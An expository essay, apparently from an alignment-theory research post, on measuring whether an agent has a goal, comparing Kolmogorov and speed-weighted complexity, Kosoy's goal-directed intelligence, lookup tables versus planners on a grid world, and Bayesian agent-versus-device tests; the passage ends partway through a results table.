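Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log₂ of p's running time), over all programs p that output x.

Because running time is counted by its logarithm, making a program twice as fast offsets one extra bit of length. Finding an n-bit password by trying every possibility can take 2ⁿ steps, which adds n bits, the same as writing the password into the program.

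A speed prior turns a penalty on length and running time into probabilities. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) propose one that gives each program a weight of 2^(−length) divided by its running time. They prove that the strings no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this prior is computable, but their method for computing it takes doubly exponential time, and they prove that no polynomial-time method exists.

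On the grid, Kt changes surprisingly little. A program can print the whole table by finding the routes one after another. The table has about 14 billion entries, and each takes perhaps 10,000 steps, so the program runs for 1.4 × 10¹⁴ steps. That adds only 47 bits to its 8,000. The two agents differ much more in what they need while they act. One must store 32 billion bits, while the other stores a short program and a record of the cells it has searched. To distinguish the agents, we have to measure what they use in preparation separately from what they use while acting.

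### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed a measure that charges for computation as well as length. She asks whether we can tell from an agent's policy alone that the agent pursues a goal, and which one.

Every policy is the best one for some goal and some beliefs about the world, so meeting this condition doesn't show that a policy is goal-directed. The reward function can reward only what the policy does, or the agent can believe that any other action leads to disaster. For example, an agent that walks in circles on the grid is rational if it is certain that every other cell contains a pit. A policy can therefore be encoded in an agent's beliefs as well as in its goal or planner.

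We might also require the policy to be much more complex than the goal and beliefs that explain it. Under length alone this is impossible, because "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is already a description of the policy. Writing U for the goal and ζ for the beliefs,

K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c.

But following that description can take an enormous amount of computation. If our measure of complexity counts computation as well as length, the policy can be far more complex than its goal.

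Kosoy treats a policy as a machine with a finite memory that receives observations one at a time and responds to each with an action. A circuit of logic gates carries out every step, and a program builds the circuit in advance. Her cost C combines five resources:

1. the length of the program
2. the size of the circuit, which stands for computing time in use
3. the memory in use, which is the circuit's depth or the number of bits the machine carries from one step to the next, whichever is larger
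4. the time the program takes to build the circuit
5. the memory the program needs for this

For a trained agent, the second and third quantities measure the resources used to run it, and the last two measure the resources used to train it. C is a weighted sum of all five, with the two times replaced by their logarithms. Kosoy suggests giving length a weight of 1 and leaves the other weights open.

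The goal U is a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less, and C measures the computation U requires, discounted in the same way. The beliefs ζ are a prior, which gives the probability of each possible next observation. Kosoy compares ζ with a default prior ζ₀, which covers every environment that such machines can simulate and favours those that need less computation. The penalty for beliefs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ζ₀‖ζ). Roughly, this is large when ζ almost rules out environments to which ζ₀ gives substantial probability, as it does when ζ is certain about the pits, and infinite when ζ rules them out completely.

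A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some U and ζ, every policy π′ that is expected to do at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

In other words, every policy that performs as well as the agent's takes at least g bits more than the goal and beliefs combined. Because this includes the simplest such policy, an agent gets no credit for reaching its target in a needlessly complicated way. An agent that always goes up gets no credit either, because its policy takes very few bits.

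### Why a relabelled policy scores zero

Suppose someone claims that an agent's goal, U_π, is to act exactly as its policy π does. U_π gives a reward of 1 as long as every action so far is the one π would have taken, and 0 otherwise.

To calculate this reward, a machine has to work out what π would do and compare it with what the agent did. The comparison is cheap, so C(U_π) ≈ C(π). The policy π also does at least as well as itself, so the inequality has to hold when π′ is π:

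C(π) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U_π) + g.

Rearranging gives

g ≤ C(π) − C(U_π) − D(ζ₀‖ζ).

The definition allows a relabelled policy as a goal, but g can't be much above zero for an agent pursuing it, because the first two terms nearly cancel and the divergence is never negative.

Here are rough figures for three possible goals of the agent that heads for (3, 5), ignoring its beliefs and the small charges for time:

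| Supposed goal | Cost of the goal in bits | Cheapest policy that does as well | Limit on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| be on (3, 5) | 200 | find a route, 8,000 | 7,800 |
| do what the policy does | 8,100 | find a route, 8,000 | −100 |
| keep away from (3, 5) | 200 | always stay, 50 | −150 |

The first goal clearly scores best, but nearly all of its 7,800 bits come from the length of the route-finding program. Changing the programming language can shift bit counts like these by up to a constant, which could be just as large. Kosoy's measure is more meaningful when the gap between policy and goal grows with the difficulty of the task. Route-finding is too easy for that, because searching a grid a thousand times larger adds only a few dozen bits if memory use isn't counted. An agent with a clear target and a working planner can therefore score low because its task is easy.

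A commenter objected that any deterministic policy can be wrapped in a reward function like U_π with hardly any added complexity. Kosoy replied that her measure excludes such reward functions because they are as complex as the policy. For a policy to have high g, it must be much more complex than the goal. The commenter doubted this could ever happen, since any way of compressing the reward function would also compress the policy.

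We can recover the policy from U_π by trying each action and seeing which one earns the reward. But the reward for being on (3, 5) is zero almost everywhere, so trying one action from a distant cell reveals nothing, and we need a search to find the policy. Kosoy answered that other reward functions can score much lower than the policy on a measure that counts both length and computation, even though the contrived U_π can't.

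She later realised that the definition also works without counting computation. In this unbounded version, K replaces C, and the default prior is the Solomonoff prior, which mixes all computable environments. No program can compute this mixture, so K(ζ) is infinite when ζ is the Solomonoff prior, and the earlier limit on K(π) no longer applies. The divergence is still zero for this ζ, because it is the default prior. A policy can therefore be far more complex than its goal even when computing time is not counted. It can have infinite g only if it is uncomputable, so no actual neural network has infinite g.

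### The opposite result from Armstrong and Mindermann

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann also include computing time in the complexity measure and conclude that this doesn't help. They consider two measures of a planner p and reward R, both of which start with the combined length of p and R. The first, like Kt, adds the logarithm of the time needed to run p on R. The second, KT, adds the time itself.

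Counting computation time doesn't penalize the degenerate pair whose planner ignores the reward, because running it takes no longer than running the policy. The greedy planner is slower because it has to check the reward for every action, and each check runs the policy again. With five actions, that adds only log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, under Kt. Under KT, it adds 40,000 if the policy takes 10,000 steps.

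Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this extra computation by letting the planner read the reward function's code. They write the reward as a wrapper that runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches. A modified greedy planner checks whether the code has this form. If it does, the planner extracts the policy's code and runs it once. Otherwise it compares the rewards as usual. It always gives the same output as the ordinary greedy planner, but on this reward it is nearly as fast as the policy itself. The same method works when the signs of the planner and the reward are both reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude in Proposition 10 that all three degenerate pairs stay close to the minimum under both measures, although two of them need a planner that can read code.

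This is consistent with Kosoy's calculation. Relabelling hardly changes the combined complexity of planner and reward, which Armstrong and Mindermann minimise, but it removes the large difference Kosoy looks for when subtracting the goal's complexity from the policy's.

Armstrong and Mindermann want to infer the planner along with the reward, so they allow any planner. Kosoy instead assumes that an agent is trying to maximise its expected utility, which rules out planners that ignore the reward or seek penalties. The agent can still make mistakes, because its policy only has to be hard to match with a short program that uses little computation. Armstrong and Mindermann would presumably call Kosoy's assumption normative, since observation alone can't justify it.

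Kosoy presented one conjecture as opposed to Armstrong's view that behaviour can't reveal preferences. Suppose a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g for each of two pairs, each consisting of a goal and a set of beliefs. Kosoy conjectured that, for any chosen margin, if g is high enough, the best policy for the second pair also comes within that margin of the best possible result for the first. Highly intelligent agents would then have well-defined goals for practical purposes.

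A commenter pointed out that two different goals could share the same best policy. Kosoy answered that she wants to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, not necessarily to identify it. If the observed agent already acts optimally, copying it is enough. She hopes for results about agents that do as well as their limited computing power allows, so that a more powerful assistant could serve the same goal better. But she said she thinks her formal statement is false, though another version might work. So nobody has yet proved that a high g determines a single goal.

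### A trained game player

Even a proof wouldn't show how a network works inside, because g depends only on the policy. A network that stores its routes and a network that computes them have the same g if they always act alike. To distinguish them, we have to charge for the network itself, and it isn't obvious what to count for a trained network.

A commenter in an online discussion about goals as short descriptions used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, as an example. Suppose the code that checks for checkmate takes 100 bytes, the code that trains the agent takes 50,000 bytes, and the resulting network takes a billion bytes. The commenter asked which of these is the agent's complexity.

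The network's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, because a program of that size could train the network for a year and then run it. The 100 bytes describe only the goal, and the commenter had in mind the billion bytes that the agent uses when it plays.

Kosoy's measure can give either of the last two answers. If the training computer performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a year's training takes about 3 × 10²² operations, which has a base-2 logarithm of about 75. If each doubling of the preparation time adds one bit to the total, the entire year adds less than ten bytes. Storing the finished network would give a lower total only if each doubling added more than 100 million bits. But memory enters C without a logarithm, and training has to keep the billion-byte network in memory. If each bit of that memory adds one bit to the total, training adds at least as much as storing the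 network.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same puzzle. AlphaZero learns from a short list of rules and a short algorithm, so by Kolmogorov's measure its weights contain almost no information, although they take up megabytes and let it play better than any human. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues resolve this by limiting the observer's computing time. They look for the program that gives the shortest total description of some data within that limit, and call the program's length the data's epiplexity. An observer who can't repeat the training within the limit has to store the result.

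Counting the network's full size would overstate the information it learned, especially for a large network trained on little data. Finzi and colleagues instead estimate this information from the training run, for example by adding up how far the prediction error at each step exceeded its final value. The estimate measures how much structure the network absorbed, but doesn't show whether that structure is a planner.

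Chess is a useful case because, as *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) explains, a naive search would take far too long and memorising the moves is futile even at a large scale. The strongest engines combine search with a network's quick estimates. But the network can also choose moves without search, using roughly the same amount of computation for every position.

Such a network might still plan. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the engine Leela Chess Zero. They found that activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where Leela found a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted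 the best move two turns ahead from the activations with 92% accuracy.

So this network has kept at least some look-ahead after learning from the results of search, but it may still choose many of its moves without using that look-ahead. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a more recent paper on chess without search, cites Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), who argue that learned priors override look-ahead in a chess network.

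A limit on a program's size can be evidence that it has structure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a giant lookup table that could converse as well as a person. The table wouldn't fit in the observable universe, so any real program with this ability must be far more compact. To explain how a compact program could converse this well, we would probably have to suppose that it represents concepts and can reason. Aaronson finds this argument interesting but hesitates to draw conclusions about consciousness from it. The similar but weaker conclusion for chess is that a good network must do more than look up positions, though it needn't search.

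### Charging for the mapping

Aaronson also applies computational limits to the mapping between a physical system and a computation. In one version of the argument about the rock, a waterfall counts as playing chess if we label its starting states as chess positions and its final states as good moves.

To get chess moves from the waterfall, we would have to turn each position into a state of the water, wait, and turn the final state back into a move. Aaronson thinks any efficient procedure for these conversions would almost certainly be able to work out the moves without the waterfall. He conjectures that for every chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that uses similar time and memory without consulting one.

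Computer scientists face the same problem when they prove that one task is at least as hard as another by solving the second with help from a solver for the first. If the procedure that uses the solver can do the second task alone, it can ignore the solver, and the proof shows nothing. They therefore restrict the procedure to something weaker, such as a machine with very little memory. For claims that a physical system carries out a computation, Aaronson likewise recommends that the translation between the system and the computation be too weak to do the computation itself.

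An unrestricted alignment map breaks this rule, since it can contain the answer to every swap. A practical check is to replace the trained network with a random one. Flexible maps still did well on some of the untrained networks that Sutter and colleagues tested, so much of their success must have come from the maps themselves.

The rule also restricts the value map. If a network stores its target as a column and a row, reading them as a cell takes no computation, but reading them as a complete policy requires the value map to compute every route. Recovering the target from a policy is much easier, because the target is the only cell where the agent stays put.

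Kolmogorov complexity doesn't capture this difference, because a reversible function and its inverse have the same complexity up to a constant. Finzi and colleagues point out that this symmetry disappears when computing time is limited. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard.

A charge on the value map therefore gives us a reason to call the variable a target cell instead of a policy. It doesn't rule out the mirror-image reading, which needs only a subtraction, and it doesn't show that the network plans. If the goal variable holds a policy index from 1 to 25 and the rest of the network looks up every route, the target-cell reading still has the lowest charge, because a list matching the indices to cells takes only 84 bits, while translating them into policies takes a route-finder or a set of tables.

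### Choosing the prices

All of these measures depend on how heavily they penalize computation relative to length, and the two speed priors that Filan and colleagues compare set this penalty differently. Under their own prior, a program that is 10 bits longer is equally likely if it is 1,024 times faster. Under Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior, it would have to be about a million times faster, because each extra bit counts twice.

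The weights on time and memory also determine how much credit a policy gets for heavy computation in Kosoy's measure. Aaronson puts perfect play on an ordinary chessboard at roughly 10⁶⁰ steps, a number whose base-2 logarithm is about 200. With a weight of 1 on the logarithm of time and a weight of 0 on memory, the computation adds only 200 bits to a perfect player's total, and a change of programming language could easily make a bigger difference. With a weight of 1,000 on the logarithm of time, it adds 200,000 bits. Kosoy expects that raising the weights can lower a policy's g by at most a constant, but it can evidently raise g a great deal.

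For a particular network, we can replace some of these penalties with the network's own limits. A million parameters of 32 bits each hold 32 million bits, a thousandth of what the full table for reaching (3, 5) would take, so a network of that size can't store the table entry by entry. It could still store a compressed version, and the number and width of its layers determine how much computation it can use to unpack that version.

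## One planner shared across many goals and situations

A network can store a list of the right actions for a single layout, but that list grows with every layout and target the network has to handle, while a route-finding planner stays the same length. This suggests a stricter requirement than a short goal or a short program. One mechanism should turn many goals into the right actions in many situations, and the network should store it in far fewer bits than a list of those actions would take.

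The mechanism must be the one the network stores, because Kolmogorov complexity does not distinguish a stored list from a short program that could generate it. Under this stricter requirement, we count every route the network stores.

### Where the planner starts to win

Suppose the route-finding planner takes 2,000 bits. (The earlier figure of 8,000 bits was an upper limit for a program written out in ordinary characters.) The 25 policy tables for one layout take about 1,451 bits, which is less than the planner, but the tables for two layouts take about 2,902 bits, which is more. The goal variable takes 4.6 bits whether it holds a target cell or a policy index, so we can leave it out of the comparison.

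Storing distances between cells instead of actions delays the crossover, because the distances take only 900 bits per layout if no two cells are more than eight steps apart.

| What the network stores | 1 layout | 2 layouts | 3 layouts | 100 layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a policy table for each target | 1,451 | 2,902 | 4,354 | 145,000 |
| a table of distances | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 | 90,000 |
| a route-finding planner | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

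With two layouts, the planner beats the policy tables but still loses to the distances.

In general, with g targets, m layouts, c cells and a possible actions, the policy tables take

g × m × c × log₂ a

bits, while the planner takes a fixed number. On the 5 by 5 grid, each combination of a target and a layout costs 58 bits, so a 2,000-bit planner wins from the 35th combination on. A bigger grid favours the planner even more, because it has more targets as well as more cells. On a 10 by 10 grid, the tables for a single layout take about 23,000 bits, while the planner needs only a few extra bits to handle larger coordinates.

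The comparison is fair only if both networks choose the right action in the same set of cases, since leaving out hard cases makes any list shorter. Both must also receive the same inputs. Here, the input includes which passages are blocked. If it didn't, the planner would need to store a 40-bit map of each layout, one bit per passage, and its total would grow too, though much more slowly than the tables. The count leaves out the computation the planner does at every move.

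The coding scheme also has to be the same, which is harder to arrange. Naming "up" as the default cut one policy table from 58 bits to 47. But if we allow every kind of compression, the shortest version of the tables is probably the route-finding program itself, which leaves nothing to compare. So we have to decide how far a table can be compressed and still count as a table.

Alfred Harwood proposes a rule for this in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025). A program is a lookup table if it stores a code for every input and every output, however short the codes, and searches the list for a match. If the list has n entries in total and the i-th distinct entry appears mᵢ times, it takes at least

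Σ mᵢ × log₂(n / mᵢ)

bits. If a shorter program gives the right outputs, it can't be a lookup table in this sense.

One layout on the grid has 625 inputs and 625 outputs, so the formula gives about 8,250 bits. That is far more than the 1,451 bits in our policy tables, because the tables don't store the inputs. Each entry's position shows which case it belongs to. A 2,000-bit program could therefore contain all 25 tables and still not be a lookup table by Harwood's definition. When a commenter raised a similar problem, Harwood agreed that ruling out tables anywhere inside a program depends on the number of different outputs. The agent on the grid has only five.

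### Short descriptions of many policies

Michele Campolo's *Goals and short descriptions* uses this kind of growth to define having a goal. Suppose we have data about the environment, such as a map of a maze. Given the map, the length of a typical lookup table is roughly proportional to the number of different observations. If an agent instead learns by getting a reward at the exit, we can describe its policy with the learning procedure and a rule for recognising the exit on the map, neither of which gets longer when the maze gets bigger.

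Campolo recognises that a suitable reward function can produce any policy, which is the relabelling problem again. However, a reward function with an unrelated value for every place in the maze is as long as a lookup table, so Campolo compares the length of the rule that assigns rewards with the size of the environment. "It wants to exit mazes" briefly describes an agent's policies in a huge number of mazes, but no similarly short phrase describes an agent with arbitrary rewards.

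This proposal started from an example by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, in which two programs play tic-tac-toe equally well. One uses minimax, which works through the possible continuations of the game and assumes that each player will choose the best move. The other looks up its moves in a long list. If the winning conditions change, the minimax program can still win, but the lookup program can't. Tic-tac-toe has 4,520 unfinished positions, so a list with a move for each takes about 14,000 bits. The lookup program would need another list for each new winning condition, while the minimax program would only need the condition itself.

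A short description isn't enough by itself, because a policy that always takes the same action has an extremely short one. In the comments, Campolo replies that such an agent has a sort of goal but is bad at pursuing it, since it does nothing to ensure it can keep taking the action. Requiring many goals deals with this case more directly, because an agent that always goes up ignores its instructions and so can't pursue 25 different targets.

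### Tables too big to build

Aaronson's lookup table that could converse as well as a person is a version of an older thought experiment. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and continues in the same way. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

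One objection is that the list of conversations would be impossibly long. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. That is a good defence of a claim about definitions, but it doesn't extend to a trained network, which has to fit inside a computer.

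The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006) argues in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* that a conversation can expose a memorising machine because physical limits restrict how much it can store. Answers to a fixed set of test questions would take little storage. But if the judge chooses conversations at random, a machine that does well on the sample can probably do well on a large share of all possible conversations, and the number of these grows exponentially with their length.

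Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If less than half the board is red, the chance that three quarters of k darts land on red is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 darts and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

Shieber works out how long each conversation has to be from an estimate that the universe can store 10¹²⁰ bits, generously rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is roughly 670, so a table with an answer for every conversation of more than 670 bits wouldn't fit. English carries about five bits per word, so the limit is around 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (2014) reduces the time to 27 seconds by allowing for how long signals take to cross a store that large. For a store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in each cubic centimetre, the time is under six seconds.

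The same reasoning works on the grid, with much smaller numbers. A network with a million parameters, or 32 million bits, can store the policy tables of about 22,000 layouts. There are 557,568,000 layouts with exactly 24 open passages, so it could store the tables for about one in 25,000 of them. If researchers draw ten of these layouts at random and the network chooses correctly for every target and cell in all ten, they can conclude without testing the rest that it isn't storing the answers entry by entry.

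Ruling out a table still leaves many possible mechanisms. Block describes a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the movement of every particle in their body. It can simulate ten years with the same equations as one hour, so it doesn't need an ever-growing list. Block argues that it isn't intelligent either. Whether or not he is right, the program has no separate part that plans, even though it behaves exactly like a person who does.

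### From short programs to agents

Alex Altair, who works on the theory of agents, hopes to turn such arguments into a theorem. The agent structure problem is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), being built like an agent means having a model of the world, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values.

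Altair imagines running every policy in a large class of environments, then discarding those that perform badly or have descriptions longer than some limit. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time, so the limit should remove more tables as the runs get longer. The limit can't be too low, because a useful planner also takes some bits to describe. With two layouts on the grid, a limit of 1,500 bits would remove the planner as well as both kinds of table.

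Ideally, someone could then use a network's size, running time and performance to calculate the minimum amount of agent structure it must have. Altair says this isn't even a conjecture yet, because most of the terms have no exact definition. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, a page from Altair's research group, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" and notes that a negative answer would also be useful. It would mean that systems can perform reliably in many different environments without being built like agents, which might make them safer.

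Altair also suggests filtering by robustness instead of length, since a finite table will eventually lack an entry for some case. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, which came out of a Dovetail fellowship, proves a result of this kind. It measures robustness over a series of environments, each larger than the last and containing it, by adding up a policy's chances of success over all goals and starting states. The faster this total grows, the more robust the policy is.

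A lookup table takes a default action whenever it has no entry. As the environments grow, cases without an entry come to dominate, so the table's total can't grow faster than that of an agent that always takes the default action. A policy more robust than every agent that always takes the same action therefore can't be a lookup table, and it must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs.

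The proof assumes that a machine with finitely many internal states computes the policy by reading its input one symbol at a time. Such a machine can sort infinitely many inputs only by returning to earlier states, so it must contain at least two loops, one for each of the two actions. The proof thus derives some of the machine's structure from its behaviour and one assumption about the machine. But a machine that takes one action when its input ends in 0 and another when it ends in 1 also has these loops, and according to the post, they fall far short of an agent.

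Even a short, robust program that plans might have no separate planner. In a comment on John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Alex Flint describes an agent that works on its plan and its guesses about the world together, so it never stores an overall model of the world. Given enough time, it reaches the same plan as an agent with separate modules, though it generally needs more computation. Flint thinks it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning. Without such a result, a compact mechanism could serve many goals and still be very hard to divide into a world model and a planner.

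### A target that training never used

If training leaves out one of the 25 targets, a policy index has no entry for it. Adding one takes 58 bits for every layout, while a route-finding planner needs no addition. Setting the goal variable to a value it never took in training is therefore a more direct way to distinguish a goal from an index than counting bits. It is also a stronger test than putting familiar targets in unfamiliar layouts, where the index still has an entry for each target.

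To run this test, researchers must know which value to write. If the network stores the column and row separately, they can take column 4 from one run and row 2 from another to make (4, 2), even if (4, 2) was never a target in training. But if the network has a separate neuron for each target, the neuron for (4, 2) was never active in training, so even a network with a real planner might not respond to it correctly. A failure could therefore mean either that the network looks up its policies or that its planner can't read the new value.

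Success is stronger evidence, but only if the score measures whether the agent reaches the target. Suppose a network has no table for a new target at (4, 2) and uses the one for (3, 2), the cell to its left. With no walls, this gives the right action on 23 of the 25 cells, or 92%, because the planner moves up or down first and both targets are in the same row. But the agent always ends up on (3, 2), so it does not reach the new target from any of the 25 starting cells.

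Other tables could fail less obviously. A commenter on Harwood's post asks what happens if a table's index wraps around when it exceeds the number of entries. With 24 policies, the value 25 would then select the first policy, and the agent would take a sensible route to the wrong cell.

### A reflex that uses the goal

A simple reflex can pass all these tests without planning. Suppose the agent checks up, down, left and right in that order, takes the first open step that brings it closer to the target's row or column, and stays put if there isn't one. This rule might take 200 bits to write down. It applies to every target, including any left out of training, and its length doesn't grow with the number of layouts.

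With no walls, the reflex matches the route-finding planner for all 625 combinations of target and cell. In the layout with a wall between (3, 3) and (3, 4), it matches for 620. The five exceptions occur when the agent is next to the wall and the target is straight ahead on the other side. For example, an agent on (3, 3) with the target (3, 5) can't take any step that brings it closer, so it stays there forever.

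The reflex has a goal variable in a meaningful sense, because the variable holds a target cell, the same mechanism uses it every time, and changing it redirects the agent. But the agent never considers what will happen after its next step, so it can't move away from the target to get around a wall. The reflex is 1,800 bits shorter than the planner, so we would prefer it if we judged only by length.

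The result depends on what "closer" means. If the agent measured distance along the open passages, always moving closer would take it to the target by a shortest route. But it would need to either search for those distances, which is planning, or store them, which would take 900 bits per layout.

Altair gives another example of a rule that does well without much structure. In a maze without loops, an agent that remembers which way it is facing, follows the left wall and stops on its target will always get there. None of the 557,568,000 layouts with exactly 24 open passages contains a loop, so the agent reaches its target within 48 moves in all of them. It uses the goal only to decide when to stop. Counting arrivals would give this agent a perfect score, although many of its moves would be wrong. With the neighbouring table, most of the moves were right but the agent never arrived, so researchers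 need to check both moves and arrivals.

Harder situations can reveal when an agent relies on such rules. A commenter on Wentworth's post contrasts an ordinary thermostat with one that could keep a room at the right temperature while a hostile civilisation tried to cool it. The second would need far more than a simple response to the current temperature. The equivalent on the grid is a set of layouts in which the agent often has to move away from its target before it can reach it.

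### Partly shared heuristics

We can improve the reflex with a second rule that sends the agent left when it isn't on its target and no open step brings it closer. This corrects all five errors in the single-wall layout, so the agent takes the same action as the planner in all 625 cases. The rule probably takes only a few dozen bits, and it also helps in many other layouts.

The two rules fail if we add the wall between (2, 5) and (3, 5). An agent on (2, 5) with the target (3, 5) can't go right, so it goes left to (1, 5). From there, the first rule sends it right, and it goes back and forth forever. The network could fix this by adding a third rule or storing an exception.

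Each exception takes about 12 bits to name the target, the cell and the action. If every new layout required five exceptions, the patched reflex would need 58 more bits per layout, compared with 1,451 for separate policy tables and none for the planner. It would stay shorter than the planner for about 30 layouts. Preferring short mechanisms would therefore mean choosing the patched reflex over the planner in a test with 20 layouts, even if both networks made no mistakes. It would mean choosing the planner only if the test had more layouts, or if the layouts needed more exceptions.

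In the comments, Harwood discusses a similar mixture, a program that calculates the last digit of a number and then looks up the square of that digit in a list of ten. Harwood counts this as computing the function because a program of fixed length works for every number. In a separate thread, another commenter argues that almost all real programs combine calculation with lookup, and that knowing which algorithm a program uses nearly always matters more than knowing whether it is a table. That seems right for the grid, because the planner, the reflex and the patched reflex behave differently when the walls change, even though none of them is a table.

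Large language models may work in a similar way. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) proposes that they select and combine a huge number of shallow circuits. One commenter suggests that training might produce these circuits because each update improves the network's performance on particular examples, which favours specialised solutions, while evolution selects for abilities that help an animal throughout its life.

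Other commenters doubt that shallow parts imply shallow behaviour, because simple circuits can combine into any program and people also rely mostly on shortcuts. In the grid, for example, if the patched reflex also recorded where it had been and avoided going back unless it was stuck, it could explore a layout until it found the target. Each rule would still be simple, but together they would search by walking through the layout instead of planning ahead.

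A mechanism whose length stays the same as researchers add targets and layouts is strong evidence that the network uses its goal in the same way throughout. It isn't evidence of search, because the original reflex passes the same test as easily as the planner. To find out whether the network searches before it moves, researchers have to look inside it for the steps of a search, such as the separate distances D(left) and D(right), and check that these distances aren't stored too.

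## Scoring goals by how well they predict behaviour

Finding the steps of a search inside a network is slow, and impossible for anyone who can only watch what the system does. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure from behaviour alone how well a goal explains a system's actions. They haven't agreed on a definition, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats precise, measurable definitions of "goal" and "belief" as an open problem. But many proposals share the idea that a goal explains behaviour to the extent that it lets us describe the behaviour more briefly than a plain record would.

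### Patterns as shorter descriptions

The idea owes a lot to Dennett's intentional stance. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether beliefs and desires are real or only useful fictions, and begins with a simpler case, a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. A dot-by-dot record takes 900 bits. If a few dots have the wrong colour, stating the rule and listing the exceptions is still far shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone has found that description.

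Dennett argues that sending a picture's name instead of the picture does not shorten the message. The names must belong to a general system, and naming every possible 900-dot picture takes 900 bits per name. A policy index has the same weakness, since it is short only because the planner stores the tables.

Dennett then applies this to goals. His example is a chess program running in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. We could predict the program's next move by updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or we could treat it as a player trying to win and look for a good move. The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less computation. Later measures mostly count bits rather than computation.

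### From probabilities to bits

Suppose a quarter of the dots in the picture have the wrong colour. Listing the positions of 225 exceptions would take about 2,200 bits, which is worse than the plain record. A better code uses short codewords for likely outcomes and long ones for unlikely outcomes. The best length for an outcome with probability P is

−log₂ P bits.

A dot that matches the rule has a probability of 0.75 and takes 0.42 bits to encode, while one that doesn't match takes 2 bits. The whole picture then takes about 730 bits, so the bars still count as a real pattern.

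This turns any comparison of probabilities into a comparison of lengths. If hypothesis A gives a record the probability P_A and hypothesis B gives it P_B, then A's description is shorter by

log₂(P_A / P_B) bits.

A ratio of 1,024 is a saving of 10 bits. If we considered the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of A are now 1,024 to 1.

On the 5 by 5 grid without walls, an agent starts on (1, 1), moves up four times and right twice, then stays on (3, 5). One hypothesis is that it uses the route-finding planner with one of 25 equally likely targets. Only the target (3, 5) produces all seven actions, so their probability is 1/25, or 4.6 bits. The other hypothesis is that each cell has its own action, with all five actions equally likely. The agent visited seven different cells, so the probability is (1/5)⁷, or 1 in 78,125, which is 16.3 bits. The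 actions are therefore 3,125 times more likely under the goal hypothesis, and describing them takes 11.6 fewer bits.

Suppose we also allow rewards that encode a policy, as in the degenerate pairs. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ of these, one for each possible table. If every goal is equally likely, the 25 targets get almost none of the probability, and the probability of the behaviour under the goal hypothesis falls to almost exactly (1/5)⁷. The ratio is then almost exactly 1, so the goal hypothesis predicts the behaviour no better than the alternative.

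If the targets share half the prior probability and the policy rewards share the other half, the agent's walk to (3, 5) still favours the goal hypothesis by about 1,560 to 1. But an agent that walks in circles now fits the goal hypothesis half as well as it fits the table, because some policy reward always matches. If the two hypotheses start at even odds, the probability that an agent has a goal can't fall below a third, whatever the agent does. So any measure of this kind depends heavily on which goals it allows and how it weights them.

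### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use such a ratio to estimate the probability that a system is an agent. They describe a device by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent by the function it tries to maximise. The device hypothesis is a weighted average over many possible devices, and the agent hypothesis is a weighted average over many possible agents. The two hypotheses start with equal probability.

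The test used an object moving around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its last move and to what is in front of it: a wall, an empty cell or a balloon of a particular colour. That gives 24 combinations, each with its own action. An agent heads for one of the four balloons by a shortest route but makes mistakes at an unknown rate, so the calculation averages over all possible rates.

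Orseau and colleagues report their results with natural logarithms. In bits, three of them are as follows, with the plain record added at 2 bits for each choice among four moves:

| Behaviour | Plain record | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 50 | 26 | 54 |
| takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 132 | 121 | 104 |
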